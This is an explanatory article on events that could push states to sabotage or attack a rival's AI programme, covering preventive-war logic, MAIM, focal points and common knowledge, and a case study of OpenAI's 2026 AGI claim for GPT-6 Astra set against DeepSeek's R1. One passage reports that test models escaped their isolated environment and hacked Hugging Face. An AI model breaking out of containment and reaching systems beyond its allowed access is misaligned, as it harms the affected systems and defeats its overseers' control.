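# Events that could trigger an international crisis over AI

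## Why would states need a trigger if AI advances gradually?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. Some strategists fear that a government that sees a rival approaching either one will take preventive action, meaning sabotage, cyberattack, military attack or severe coercion to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Preemption, by contrast, responds to an attack that the defender believes is imminent. Israel acted preventively when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since Iraq was still years away from a bomb. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai.

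Israel's government wanted to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radiation over Baghdad. AI improves in many steps, without a comparable deadline, so a government that wants to stop a rival has to choose at which step to act. A trigger, meaning a datable event after which a government moves from watching a rival's AI programme to acting against it, could settle that choice.

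Reaching AGI might not give states a clear trigger, because people disagree about where the threshold is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to equal the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. It adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage expected that by the end of 2027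 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. They disagree partly about the technology, but they are also forecasting different things. Kreps means a system that can reason and plan on its own across many domains, while Brundage leaves robotics out of his forecast. Two governments could examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether its owner has AGI. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold as unknown and potentially unknowable.

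### Why a declining state might attack

The fear of preventive war is much older than AI. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth, and the power shifts it produces, among the causes of war. Any explanation of such a war must also show why the two sides can't settle, given that war harms both.

In a hypothetical example, two states dispute something worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting a war over it. Today the stronger state has a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 70 minus 10, or 60 units, to it. The weaker state could expect 30 minus 10, or 20. Any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 units is better than war for both, and they ought to be able to agree on one.

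Now suppose both expect the odds to reverse in ten years. The state that is weaker now will then accept no less than 60, which leaves at most 40 for the other. It can promise today, perhaps sincerely, never to ask for more than its present share. But nobody can hold it to that promise once it is the stronger of the two, and its future leaders may not feel bound by it. The declining state can therefore expect 60 from fighting now and at most 40 from waiting, so it does better by attacking. (The rising state could still prevent the war if it had enough to hand over in advance.) Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when neither state is especially aggressive or misinformed. The standard treatment is James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", on which Burdette and Demelash draw.

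### What raises or lowers the pressure

Burdette and Demelash, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, asked whether AGI could lead states to act on this logic. They assumed that rapid progress continues, rather than forecasting the technology, and worked out the political consequences. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

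Most of the argument about AI concerns the power shift. According to the RAND account, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first mover's lead to last. The case for a quick shift rests on what Rendall and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up further improvement. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

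Fearon himself doubts the military half of this argument. In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not much improve a state's ability to take territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, because the defender has too many ways to keep some warheads usable, including decoys, randomised deployment and smuggling. If he is right, a nuclear power that reached AGI second would be worse off but could survive, and much of the pressure disappears. Slow adoption would also reduce the pressure, because a state that is behind has time to catch up when a technology takes years to spread through an economy and an army.

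An attack might also fail to stop a rival's AI programme. Bombing Osirak destroyed the reactor, but a rival that loses a data centre still has its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its models elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate an AI programme. States can make an attack even less attractive by dispersing and hardening their data centres and keeping spare capacity, as the RAND researchers recommend in the passages Clark quotes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to prioritise resilience over winning the race or slowing it.

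The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless. Covert sabotage is less risky, partly because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that this weakens any deterrent that depends on the threat of retaliation. So a low probability of preventive war does not imply a low probability of sabotage.

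Finally, leaders have less to lose by fighting early if they expect to fight a rival anyway, or expect it to make intolerable demands once it is stronger. China and the United States already worry about a possible war over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same result. A state that already has AGI has less to fear than its rival, but it knows what the technology can do, and if AGI brings military advantages, it can attack with smaller losses and a better chance of success. The state that is behind would risk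 war with a strong opponent over a capability it has never seen. If this is right, the dangerous event might be the runner-up's breakthrough, when the leader sees that its monopoly is about to end.

All four variables depend on leaders' perceptions, so the "low" estimate is less reassuring than it sounds. Clark infers that teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. Mueller also stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, whether or not they are correct.

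### MAIM and the missing threshold

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a well-known proposal for using the threat of preventive action to create stability. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They claim that a state with sole possession of a superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone's survival. They argue that other powers will therefore sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, through anything from covert operations against training runs (the long computations that produce a model) to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Since every state can foresee this response, none should dare to make the bid. MAIM is both a prediction about how states will behave and advice on how to keep the peace.

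Deterrence works only if rivals can see what each other are doing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is fairly confident that China will track American AI closely, and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent it. But rivals that can see a project may still not know when it has gone too far.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, with two colleagues, made this one of several objections to MAIM. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, they argued, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch the attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, develops the point into a picture of how superintelligence would arrive. He expects a thousand incremental steps where MAIM's proponents imagine a leap. He also expects the steps to be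 uneven. An AI system might surpass people in one field and make much slower headway in biology or strategic decision-making, where causes are tangled and chance plays a large part. Even where the gains are real, somebody still has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods, which can take years. And he thinks the technical routes will multiply, as developers move beyond today's language models, so that there may be no single project whose progress tells outsiders how close a country is. On this view, no moment comes at which one state acquires the power to dominate the rest, and therefore none at which a rival has to strike or submit. (Hendrycks has since replied to critics of MAIM, and Mazarr would replace the scheme with mutual restraint and resilience.)

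Mazarr's forecast could be wrong if an intelligence explosion compressed the thousand steps into a short period. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if they could see such an explosion under way in a rival's leading systems. But AI would still advance in steps, and outsiders would see only some of them.

### Does gradual progress calm rivals or leave them waiting for an event?

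In the earlier example of two states with 100 units between them, suppose the odds shift by one percentage point a year for forty years. The declining state would lose about 1 unit by waiting a year and 10 by going to war, so waiting is better, and a small concession from the rising state would make up the difference. A leader who looks only one year ahead therefore never attacks. Over the forty years, though, the declining state loses 40 units, so a leader who considers the whole decline may want to attack immediately.

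Mazarr expects governments to behave more like the first leader. He thinks the jagged, gradual character of AI progress will be plain enough to curb any temptation to use force, and he sees no sign yet that Washington or Beijing views it differently. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese officials see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. People who don't believe that a decisive technology is coming have no reason to bomb it, and IAPS says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will scale up to superintelligence.

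Gradual progress may only postpone a state's decision to act against a rival. Leaders may decide that the rival's slow gains have become intolerable, yet find nothing in any one intelligence report that justifies acting now rather than a month later. They also need the support of generals, ministers and allies, each of whom may hesitate unless the others move. A striking event could solve both problems by serving as a focal point, an option or moment that stands out so clearly that people who must act together each expect the others to choose it.

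In her essay for the volume she wrote with colleagues, Kreps sees the main danger in the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends faster development, provided that governments can observe one another's progress. Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his colleagues were closer to Kreps's view than his later optimism suggests. They warned that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because the critical moment would be so hard to identify.

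Much therefore depends on how visible the steps are. Slow progress that both sides can follow leaves time for bargaining. If the progress is hidden, each side has to guess how much it has missed, and one revelation can expose years of change at once. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* leaves open whether uncertainty about AGI would make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and distance they cannot judge. The present calm does not settle the matter either, because if leaders are waiting for an event, we would expect calm until it happens.

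Mazarr allows that things could change if a single, profound threshold emerged. He also expects a long series of alarming incidents, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure or models that cause harm on their own, though he thinks none would give any country dominance. Each incident would still happen at a specific time, unlike the gradual shift in power.

### Trigger, warning indicator, red line and pretext

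The Cuban missile crisis shows how a trigger differs from a warning indicator and a red line, which people often confuse with it. In late August 1962 an American spy plane photographed new Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. The photographs were a warning indicator, an observable sign that a development is under way, and did not by themselves oblige Washington to act. On 4 September President Kennedy set a red line, a limit announced in advance with a threat attached to crossing it, when he said publicly that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles on the island. The trigger came in mid-October, when new photographs showed medium-range ballistic missile sites, and within a week Kennedy had announced a naval blockade. A trigger does not need a red line before it, since an event that nobody has thought to forbid can have the same effect.

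A pretext is an event that a government uses to justify what it has already decided to do. On 31 August 1939, German operatives staged an attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz and blamed Poland, which Hitler had already ordered his army to invade the next morning. An event is a pretext if the government would have acted at about the same time without it. With AI, even people inside the government may find it hard to tell whether that is true. If a cabinet has worried for years about a rival's progress and then acts within days of an alarming event, the event may have affected only the timing.

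## What must an event do to set off preventive action?

An event can push a government towards preventive action by changing what leaders believe about a rival, or by coordinating the agencies, allies and voters who would act only if they expected others to act too. Many events do both, but an event can do either one alone.

The exposure of Iran's second uranium enrichment plant in 2009, at Fordow near Qom, mainly helped the American, British and French governments coordinate. According to Time's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, the CIA had known about the plant for three years, and that summer its director told staff to prepare a presentation on it with European agencies. Iran then learned that its secret was out, and in September it sent the International Atomic Energy Agency a vague letter admitting to a new pilot plant. Within days the three Western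 governments briefed the agency and announced the plant's existence together. In a background briefing on the morning of the announcement, preserved by the American Presidency Project, White House officials said they were sharing very sensitive intelligence with Russia, China and Germany to build a coalition.

American analysts knew little more about the plant that day than they had a week earlier, but now every government knew that the others knew. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* records that Russia's president voiced concern the same day and urged Iran to cooperate with inspectors. China moved more slowly, and the White House officials said that Beijing was still absorbing the news. Much of the intelligence was new to Russia and China, so the disclosure probably also changed beliefs there. Both voted for further United Nations sanctions in June 2010, though it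 is hard to tell how much the disclosure contributed. Nobody bombed Fordow at the time, though the United States did in June 2025.

### Why a secret report may not be enough

Suppose two allies are considering joint sabotage of a rival's AI project. Each gains 10 units if both take part and loses 20 if it acts alone, so each should join only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to join. They separately receive the same alarming intelligence report, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other has it. Both stay out, even though both would gain by acting together.

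Private confirmation doesn't solve the problem. If the first ally finds out that the second has the report, the second still doesn't know that the first has it, and stays out. The first expects this and stays out too. They could exchange messages, but whoever sent the last one would not know whether it had arrived. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that, in a game of this kind, no finite number of confirmations makes the risky choice safe. If the allies instead watch the same announcement together, they have common knowledge: each knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which applies the idea to uprisings against governments, notes that common knowledge requires a public event.

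The event only needs to be common knowledge among those who must act. Ministers who read a report together have common knowledge of it, even if nobody else has heard of it. They could then agree on covert sabotage, but they could not win the support of voters or a wide coalition for an open attack without telling them something about the event.

People also sometimes assume common knowledge where the theory says there is none. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of two people witnessing the same event, such as a coffee spill, and asked whether one could attribute to the pair a belief with 18 layers of "he knows that she knows". When the two had watched in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed, and 17.5% still agreed when each had watched in private. In *The Curse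 of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) found the same mistake when people had to play a game themselves. Across three experiments, their 802 participants tried to coordinate on very little shared knowledge despite huge penalties for failure. Officials might likewise act on a secret report because they wrongly assume that their allies will follow. These experiments are weak evidence about cabinets, which can call an ally and ask, but they suggest that publicity makes coordination easier without being strictly necessary.

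Coordination can improve even when nobody learns anything new about the rival. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) proves a version of this for two players whose information becomes more alike in a particular sense. Neither changes its estimate of the facts, but each grows more confident that the other shares it. A joint intelligence assessment could have this effect on allies. But *Crisis without Collapse* argues that personalised media feeds deprive the public of signals that everyone knows everyone else has seen. If so, even a shocking event might fail to unite a country.

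An event must also stand out for people to coordinate on it. The American Economic Association recounts that when Thomas Schelling's students were asked when and where they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that such focal points must be unique as well as prominent. He gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones. He thought that "incidents" help riots to form in the same way, since a crowd without a leader needs a signal that everyone will act on at once. He also argued that tacit agreements cannot rest on differences of degree. In the Second World War both sides could settle on using no gas, whereas "some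 gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A slightly higher score for a rival's latest AI model is also a difference of degree.

### Six tests for a trigger

Whether an event could serve as a trigger depends on six things.

| Test | Question | An event that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Do those who must act know about it, and know that the others know? | A breakthrough that a company keeps to itself |
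| Datable | Did it happen at a particular time? | A slow rise in the share of research that AI systems do |
| Attributable | Can leaders tell which state or company was responsible? | A cyberattack by unknown hackers |
| Informative about future power | Is it much likelier if the rival is heading for a decisive lead than if it isn't? | A boast that a company would make either way |
| Early enough | Is there still time to act before the rival gains its advantage? | The use of a finished weapon in war |
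| Tied to something force could stop | Would destroying or disabling something set the rival back? | The publication of a new training method |

Fordow did well on all six. The White House officials made a good case that it was informative. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to make commercial sense but enough to produce material for a bomb or two a year, so a state that wanted only nuclear power had little reason to build it. The officials also thought the plant would not be able to operate for at least a few months. It was a building in a known place, though heavily protected.

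An AI event will rarely meet the tests as well, partly because they conflict. Early signs of a decisive lead are likely to be ambiguous, and by the time the evidence is conclusive, the rival may already have its advantage. Similarly, if a developer publishes its model weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone can examine what it has achieved, but copies soon exist in many countries and no attack could undo their spread.

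### An illustrative calculation

A government acts if p × e × L exceeds C, where p is the probability that the rival gains a decisive lead if left alone, e is the probability that action prevents this, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the loss from acting, including any retaliation. With the invented values e = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 10, action is worthwhile if p is above 10 ÷ 30, or one third. These terms roughly cover three of the four variables that Burdette and Demelash identified; a belief that war is coming anyway would lower C.

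The government starts at p = 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, which makes the expected benefit of acting 3 units. Then an event occurs that is three times as likely if the rival is on track for a decisive lead as it is if the rival isn't. The odds triple to 3 to 9, so p rises to 0.25 and the expected benefit to 7.5, which is still too low for the government to act. A second, independent event of the same strength triples the odds again, to 9 to 9. Now p is 0.50, the expected benefit is 15, and the government acts. The second event was no more alarming than the first, so someone who looked at it alone would think the government had overreacted.

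Two events are independent here if, once we know whether the rival is on track, one does not make the other more likely. Events with a shared cause are often not independent. Suppose a memo about a breakthrough leaks, and a minister then celebrates the breakthrough in a speech. If the minister relied only on the memo, the speech would have followed whether or not the memo was true, so p should stay at 0.25. If the minister also had other evidence, the speech can raise p. To bring p up to one third, the speech would have to be at least 1.5 times more likely, given the memo, if the rival is on track than if it is not. A government that treats the two events as independent when the minister relied only on the memo will act on a p of 0.50 instead of 0.25, and will accept a loss of 10 for an expected benefit of 7.5.

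A government that waits for a second event may also miss its chance to act. If the rival disperses its computers in the meantime and e falls to 0.15, the expected benefit at p = 0.50 is only 7.5.

Allies matter because they affect C, the cost of acting. Suppose C is 10 with their help and 20 without it. At p = 0.50, the government should act only if its allies join. It therefore needs to know what they have seen as well as what its own analysts believe.

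### Leaders' beliefs and a China that prefers to follow

Mueller argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders' beliefs matter more to stability than the true rate of progress towards AGI. An event can therefore set off an attack only if leaders believe it signals a real breakthrough, and a false alarm can be enough. Mazarr similarly expects perceptions to be at least as important as reality.

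Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential when its rival is insecure. He doubts Washington could do much to limit the overselling, because AI companies have more influence over how people see AGI and strong reasons to talk it up to investors.

He also warns against assuming that Beijing wants to stop American progress. China's leaders might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to make better use of it. Sabotage could then backfire by damaging the research that Chinese spies were trying to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In the calculation above, a state that expects to catch up quickly might put L at 20 instead of 100. Even if the rival were certain to succeed, the expected benefit of acting would then be only 0.3 × 20,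 or 6 units, which is less than the cost of 10. Fearon's view that nuclear weapons would still protect the state that comes second also implies a smaller L.

An event might still shake that confidence, for instance by convincing Beijing that copying had become impossible. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race could plausibly feel the strategic desperation that led Japan's leaders into a disastrous war in 1941. Japan is the only historical case he names, and its leaders faced an oil embargo as well as a forecast of loss.

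### How a trigger differs from a warning shot

People who work on AI governance hope, or fear, that a "warning shot", usually an accident or attack that does serious but limited harm, will persuade governments to restrain AI development. To have this effect, the event must be likely enough to happen and must come in time for a response. It must also be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

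Several of these conditions resemble the six tests. A sudden event can be dated, and both kinds of event must come early enough. An event everyone expected is unlikely to change anyone's mind. But a trigger needn't be visceral. The Fordow evidence was largely a technical argument about centrifuges, and the governments that had to act could follow it.

A warning shot differs from a trigger mainly in where the blame falls. A warning shot must make people blame AI and want less of it, whereas a trigger must make a government fear one particular rival, and that government may well speed up its own programme in response. A display of superior military AI would probably make a poor warning shot, since most governments that saw it would want the technology for themselves, but it could still alarm a rival enough to act. If a country's own AI system caused a disaster at home, voters might demand restraint,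 but their government would have no foreign project to attack.

In both cases the reaction depends on what people already believe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people whose existing view of the world gives it meaning. Others may draw the opposite lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines that a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon and AI companies then insist that they must hurry to build a better defence. Governments can likewise disagree about how informative a trigger is. If two governments watch the same demonstration, the one that expects an intelligence explosion will raise its p much further.

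Even a warning that everyone understands might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first. ("Preemption" here means deploying before the rival does, not attacking it.) Suppose that the winner's prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10, and there is an even chance of losing control of the system, in which case each player loses 100. The first to deploy can expect 25 − 50 − 10, or −35. The other gets no prize but shares the risk, so it can expect −50. Both therefore prefer to go first, even though they expect a loss. If an accident then convinces them that each would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the figures become −85 and −100, and going first is still better by 15.

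This result depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy anyway. If both held back, neither would lose anything. Tan contrasts the model with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that mutual restraint can be stable if the players choose before the race has started and the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's players also have no way to attack each other. A state that could disable the rival's project might prefer that to racing or holding back, so a frightening accident could increase the pressure for sabotage even if it did not encourage restraint.

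### Could leaders act on a trend alone?

Leaders might not need an event to take preventive action. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot game in which the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate with or sabotage the other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which they can reach without learning anything new. Root finds that repeating the game or adding AGI "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry worse, although shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible.

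A one-shot game does not model time, though, so it can show that two states have a motive for sabotage but not when they would begin. The earlier calculation can give a date. If p starts at 0.10 and rises by one percentage point a month, it passes one third after 24 months, and a leader who trusted the formula would act then. But real leaders cannot measure p precisely enough to see much difference between month 23 and month 24.

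Past wars suggest that long-term trends give states a motive to fight, and that specific events often determine when they do. German leaders had worried about Russia's growing strength for years before the assassination at Sarajevo in 1914. Japan's planners had long known that their country depended on American oil, but they decided on war only after the embargo in the summer of 1941. It is easy to pick such cases in hindsight, however, and historians still argue about how much the fear of decline mattered in 1914.

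An annual intelligence estimate or a new president's policy review can also force a government to decide whether to act, even if the rival has done nothing unusual that month. Monitoring might force a decision too. Tan expects reliable verification of AGI research to slow the race as long as inspectors find that a rival is far behind, but to be destabilising near the end of the race, when they might report that the rival is about to break out.

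The objection is strongest for covert action that takes few resources. Mueller observes that strong defences do little to deter such an attack, because even a tiny chance of success may justify it, and some ways of attacking AI targets take very few resources. If C falls from 10 to 2 in the calculation, p only has to exceed about 0.07, and the government's starting estimate is already 0.10. A few officials could approve such an operation without persuading allies or voters. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and is attributed by most analysts to the United States and Israel, did not depend on public support. Sabotage of AI projects could also begin without public support, in response to a trend. Outsiders might hear of it only when the victim discovered it, and that discovery would be an event for the victim.

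## Would a company's claim to have built AGI alarm a rival state?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". A claim to have built AGI seems likely to alarm a rival state because it puts a date on the threshold that strategists worry about, but Brockman hedged his. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, although he had once predicted a single big moment (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from a trade site in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras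 Tour*). None of these remarks concerned military power or a lead over China, which would matter most to a rival government.

Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

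News coverage dropped some of Brockman's hedges. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) noted that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI, but on the same day *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) said that the company itself had described the model as likely marking AGI's onset. Two days later, Sina's *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代”* (2026) gave Chinese readers the stronger version, relaying a report that OpenAI had announced reaching the AI industry's most sought-after milestone. An intelligence service would presumably check the original wording, but a minister reading the headlines might not.

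### Why the claim carried little information

Suppose a company has a 60% chance of claiming AGI if its country is heading for a decisive lead and a 50% chance if it isn't. The claim is then only 1.2 times as likely in the dangerous case. It would raise the government's estimate of p in the earlier calculation from 0.10 to about 0.12, far below the one third at which the government would act. These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to think the real ratio was low.

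Nobody could check the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that the "AGI era" had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but elsewhere the company has described it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans, at what, and with which tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch.

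Brockman did boast about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini gives the score as 99.9% with elaborate supporting tools and 66% with the standard ones. Even 66% was far above the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous best model. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI also had money at stake. It was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, soon backed Brockman, writing that AGI had arrived. His endorsement adds little support to the claim because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

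### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Declaring AGI would once have had large legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to the company's technology, but the deal excluded AGI and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had built it. The exclusion was meant to stop a commercial partner from controlling such a powerful technology. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early if it ever wanted to limit Microsoft's rights. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

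In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. Within a year they had revised the deal again and removed the AGI trigger. Brockman mentioned this at the Astra briefing when he explained why he was not making a formal declaration.

Under the October 2025 terms, a rival government could have waited for the panel's verdict on a formal declaration of AGI. By September 2026, OpenAI could say it had built AGI without losing anything, and nobody was required to check the claim.

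### How Washington, Beijing and investors responded

American officials learned little from the claim because they had already seen the model. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported in June that the company had agreed to give the government previews of its latest models. In July Altman was due to brief the administration on a model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026). The government then reviewed Astra before its release and, by Brockman's account, asked for no changes. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the review was voluntary and expressly was not clearance.

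Other events prompted the louder political reaction, which came ten days after the launch. A safety researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and several chief executives had called for slower development. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that President Trump responded that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that whoever wins AI wins. Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like a Trojan horse. Trump's remark may have worried Beijing more than Brockman's did because it suggested that the president thinks the race has a single winner, even though it revealed nothing new about American technology.

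The Chinese government almost certainly knew about the AGI claim. The Chinese press debated it within two days, in articles such as TMTPost's *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* ("GPT-6 Astra launches: has the AGI era really arrived?"). But the American AI executive whom the foreign ministry criticized that month was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had urged Washington to hold back Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. The next day he called for safeguards to keep AI under control and pointed to a new edition of China's AI safety framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true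 multilateralism* (2026). Neither statement mentioned Astra or AGI. In public, Beijing objected to a proposal to restrain China, though Chinese intelligence may have reacted to the AGI claim in ways that outsiders cannot see.

Astra's hacking ability had more tangible effects. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safeguards, gave it the company's first "critical" cybersecurity rating and blocked its most advanced hacking functions. This would probably have happened even if Brockman had never used the word AGI.

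Investors' reaction is harder to measure because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares and its partners' share prices move for many other reasons.

### DeepSeek's R1 caused more alarm without the label

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek did not claim that R1 was AGI, but a week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

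R1 changed beliefs because DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run it and check what it could do. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and many Americans had assumed that this kept Chinese developers well behind. DeepSeek also said that the final training run of the model underlying R1 had cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. It had published that figure in December, weeks before the panic of 27 January, so investors mostly learned that day how seriously other investors were taking the news.

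Governments responded mainly with restrictions on DeepSeek's products, and none is known to have sabotaged the company. Italy blocked the app within days over data protection, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads. In April the United States began to require a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier export rules. R1 had strengthened the case for tighter controls, but American officials had other reasons too, and they reversed course in July. Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project sometimes described as an answer to R1, was announced six days before the market fell.

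DeepSeek's R1 narrowed an American lead in AI, and the American response was mild. But this is a weak test of Burdette and Demelash's finding about states that fear losing an AGI monopoly, because the United States did not have one.

### What would make a claim credible?

An endorsement by the company's government would carry more weight, because officials may have seen test results that the public has not. They would also be taking a risk, since announcing a decisive lead invites sabotage. But politicians also like to boast, and their views of AGI change. In 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, called AGI "overhyped" (Fortune, 2025). If Washington had endorsed Brockman's claim, Beijing would have had trouble judging the evidence, because the terms of the American review are secret and Brockman declined to explain how it worked.

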